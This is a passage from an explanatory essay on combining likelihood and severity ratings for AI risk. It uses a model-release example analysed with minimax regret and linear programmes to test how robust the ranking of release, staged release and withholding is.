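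Multiplying scores by the likelihood of each state also introduces state factors. With likelihood ratings of 5, 3 and 1 for safeguards that hold, leak and fail, the choice in the release case switches from staged release to release, because the catastrophe has a low rating and now counts for little. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same effect in regulation. If regulators multiply probability by severity, an extreme but improbable harm may be classified as minimal risk. They could instead assess severity first and estimate probabilities only for systems that pass a threshold, or they could start with probability. These two procedures would put different systems on the high-risk list.

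*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several ways to combine likelihood and severity, including a simple mean, and notes that they lead to different priorities. For example, with ratings from 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 ranks above one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 if we average the ratings (3 versus 2.5), but below it if we multiply them (5 versus 6).

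### When the likelihood depends on the option

Murphy and Matthews's formula includes a rating for controls, which can differ between options. Suppose full release and staged release could both lead to an incident with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4. If controls are rated 1 under full release and 4 under staged release, the risk scores are 16 and 4. No rescaling of impacts could give the same impact two scores, because a rescaling applies one function to all the scores in a state. Here the multiplier depends on the option and can even reverse the order of two outcomes in the same state, so none of the results about harmless changes apply.

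Multiplying likelihood by impact can be a reasonable way to score an option in a given state. Whether an incident happens may depend on what the developer does, and the score should reflect this. The product is then an expected harm, but it is correct only if the likelihood ratings are proportional to probabilities and zero on the impact scale means no harm.

Ratings from 1 to 5 usually fail both requirements. In the scheme of Wisakanto and colleagues, each likelihood level is ten times as likely as the one below, so going from 2 to 4 multiplies the probability by about a hundred but only doubles the product of the likelihood and severity ratings. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the weaknesses of AI benchmarks by severity and likelihood, states that its assessors do not define a likelihood function in the statistical sense. Such ratings can help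 sort a list of problems, but subtracting one product from another gives a number with no clear meaning.

Evaluators can also count the same uncertainty twice. The columns of the release table already specify whether the safeguards hold. If evaluators multiply the harm in the last column by the chance that the safeguards fail, they shrink a regret that should enter the minimax-regret comparison at full size. The scores should account only for uncertainty that remains within a column.

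### Checking every reasonable set of gaps

The release case was small enough to solve by hand. With ten options and fifty states, nobody could spot the comparisons that determine the ranking, but a computer can check whether a ranking holds for every set of score gaps the evaluators consider reasonable.

The evaluators first choose one gap as the unit and set it to 1. For every other gap gᵢ, they agree on a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ. If they disagree, they can use the lowest and highest figures that anyone on the team is willing to defend.

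The regret r(a, s) of option a in state s is a sum of gaps. To find out whether a can ever have a larger maximum regret than b, pick a state s and solve this problem, in which the unknowns are the gaps and a number d:

maximise d

subject to:

- r(a, s) − r(b, t) ≥ d for every state t
- lᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ hᵢ for every gap i

This is a *linear programme*, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all built from sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software, including spreadsheet solvers, handles such problems quickly. The solution, d, is the largest amount by which a's regret in state s can exceed b's maximum regret. We don't know in advance which state will give a its largest regret, so we solve one programme for each state and keep the highest d.

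If the highest d is zero or less, a's maximum regret does not exceed b's for any gaps within the bounds. If it is positive, the solution includes a set of gaps for which b has the lower maximum regret, and the evaluators can judge whether those gaps are plausible.

Suppose the evaluators in the release case take g₃, the step from no significant effect to moderate benefit, as their unit. They agree that g₁ lies between 5 and 1,000, g₂ between 1 and 4, and g₄ between 0.5 and 2. To test staged release against its two rivals, we need six programmes, with these results for d:

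| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards leak | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release against release | −4 | −6 | −5 |
| Staged release against withholding | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

All three figures against release are negative, so staged release beats release by at least 4 units, even though the evaluators put almost no limits on g₁. Only one figure against withholding is positive, the 2.5 that comes from setting g₂ to 4 and g₄ to 0.5. An evaluator who thinks serious harm is that bad and large benefit that small should withhold the model. If the team can agree that g₂ is at most 1.5, that figure drops to 0, and withholding can at best tie with staged release.

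Other judgements can easily be added as constraints if they are linear. For example, "the step from catastrophe to serious harm is at least ten times the next one" becomes g₁ ≥ 10g₂. Checking a full ranking only requires comparing each option with the one just below it. With ten options and fifty states, this takes 9 × 50 = 450 programmes, each with one unknown per level of the scale.

State factors make the problem harder because the product of a factor and a gap is not linear when both are unknown. An analyst can avoid this by giving each state its own set of gaps and requiring, for example, that each gap be between half and twice the corresponding gap in a reference state. This allows more combinations than true state factors would, since the multiplier can differ from gap to gap. A ranking that passes therefore also holds for every state factor in that range, but one that fails may do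 so only for combinations that no state factor could produce.

The method resembles that of a computer system that doesn't know its user's utilities and picks the option with the smallest maximum regret over all possible utilities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) discusses that approach for the weights in a transplant policy and warns that a regret bound for one set of feasible outcomes does not generally carry over to another. The same caution applies here, so the evaluators have to rerun the programmes whenever they add an option.

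### What rough scores are good for

Critics can accuse all these schemes of false precision. A 16 and a 4 look like measurements, and people will subtract and average them even if they began as somebody's impression on a scale from 1 to 5. Wisakanto and colleagues partly anticipate this by using wide bands, since exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But bands only make each entry less precise. Arithmetic with the level numbers still depends on the distances between the bands, which nobody has examined.

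Murphy and Matthews still make a good case for scoring. Teams that want to launch a product have reasons to play down its risks, and a general question such as "How likely is this system to be biased?" makes that easy. Specific questions about tests, data and affected groups are harder to dismiss, and the answers leave a record that executives and auditors can check later. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organisations, but it would plausibly improve the discussion.

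These benefits come from the questions, the descriptions of the levels and the written reasons, not from the distances between scores. The rule of thumb that each factor adds one point is a convenience. It treats large numbers of users and very sensitive data as equal steps, and it stops at 5 however many factors apply. Minimax regret subtracts one score from another, and the scores' usefulness for organising a conversation does not by itself justify that subtraction.

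Some methods need less information about severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025) builds its index of harm from a ranking of the affected groups by severity and how often recorded incidents hit each group. Minimax regret usually needs more than a ranking, but in the release case it needed only two comparisons between distances. A team can debate those comparisons far more productively than whether catastrophe is −1000 or −40, and if its members can't agree, they at least know what they disagree about.

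*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and financial losses. Measuring losses in money would put every state on one scale, but someone would still have to decide how much worse it is to lose a trillion dollars than a billion. Experts would have to supply many of the estimates, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that researchers have not yet explored the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI in much depth.

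Carpenter and colleagues see a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody has imagined many of the possible harms from AI, so nobody can assign them a probability or a loss. Minimax regret does not need probabilities, but it does need a list of states, and a missing state can matter more than any score. Suppose the evaluators in the release case had overlooked the possibility that attackers already have a comparable model and that defenders need this one. In that state, release and staged release both give L4, and withholding gives L2. Withholding then has a regret of g₂ + g₃ in that state and g₃ + g₄ when the safeguards hold. The first is always larger than g₂ and the second is always larger than g₄, so once the missing state is included, staged release beats withholding on every possible scoring of the five levels, and the evaluators no longer have to settle the hard question about serious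 harm and large benefit.
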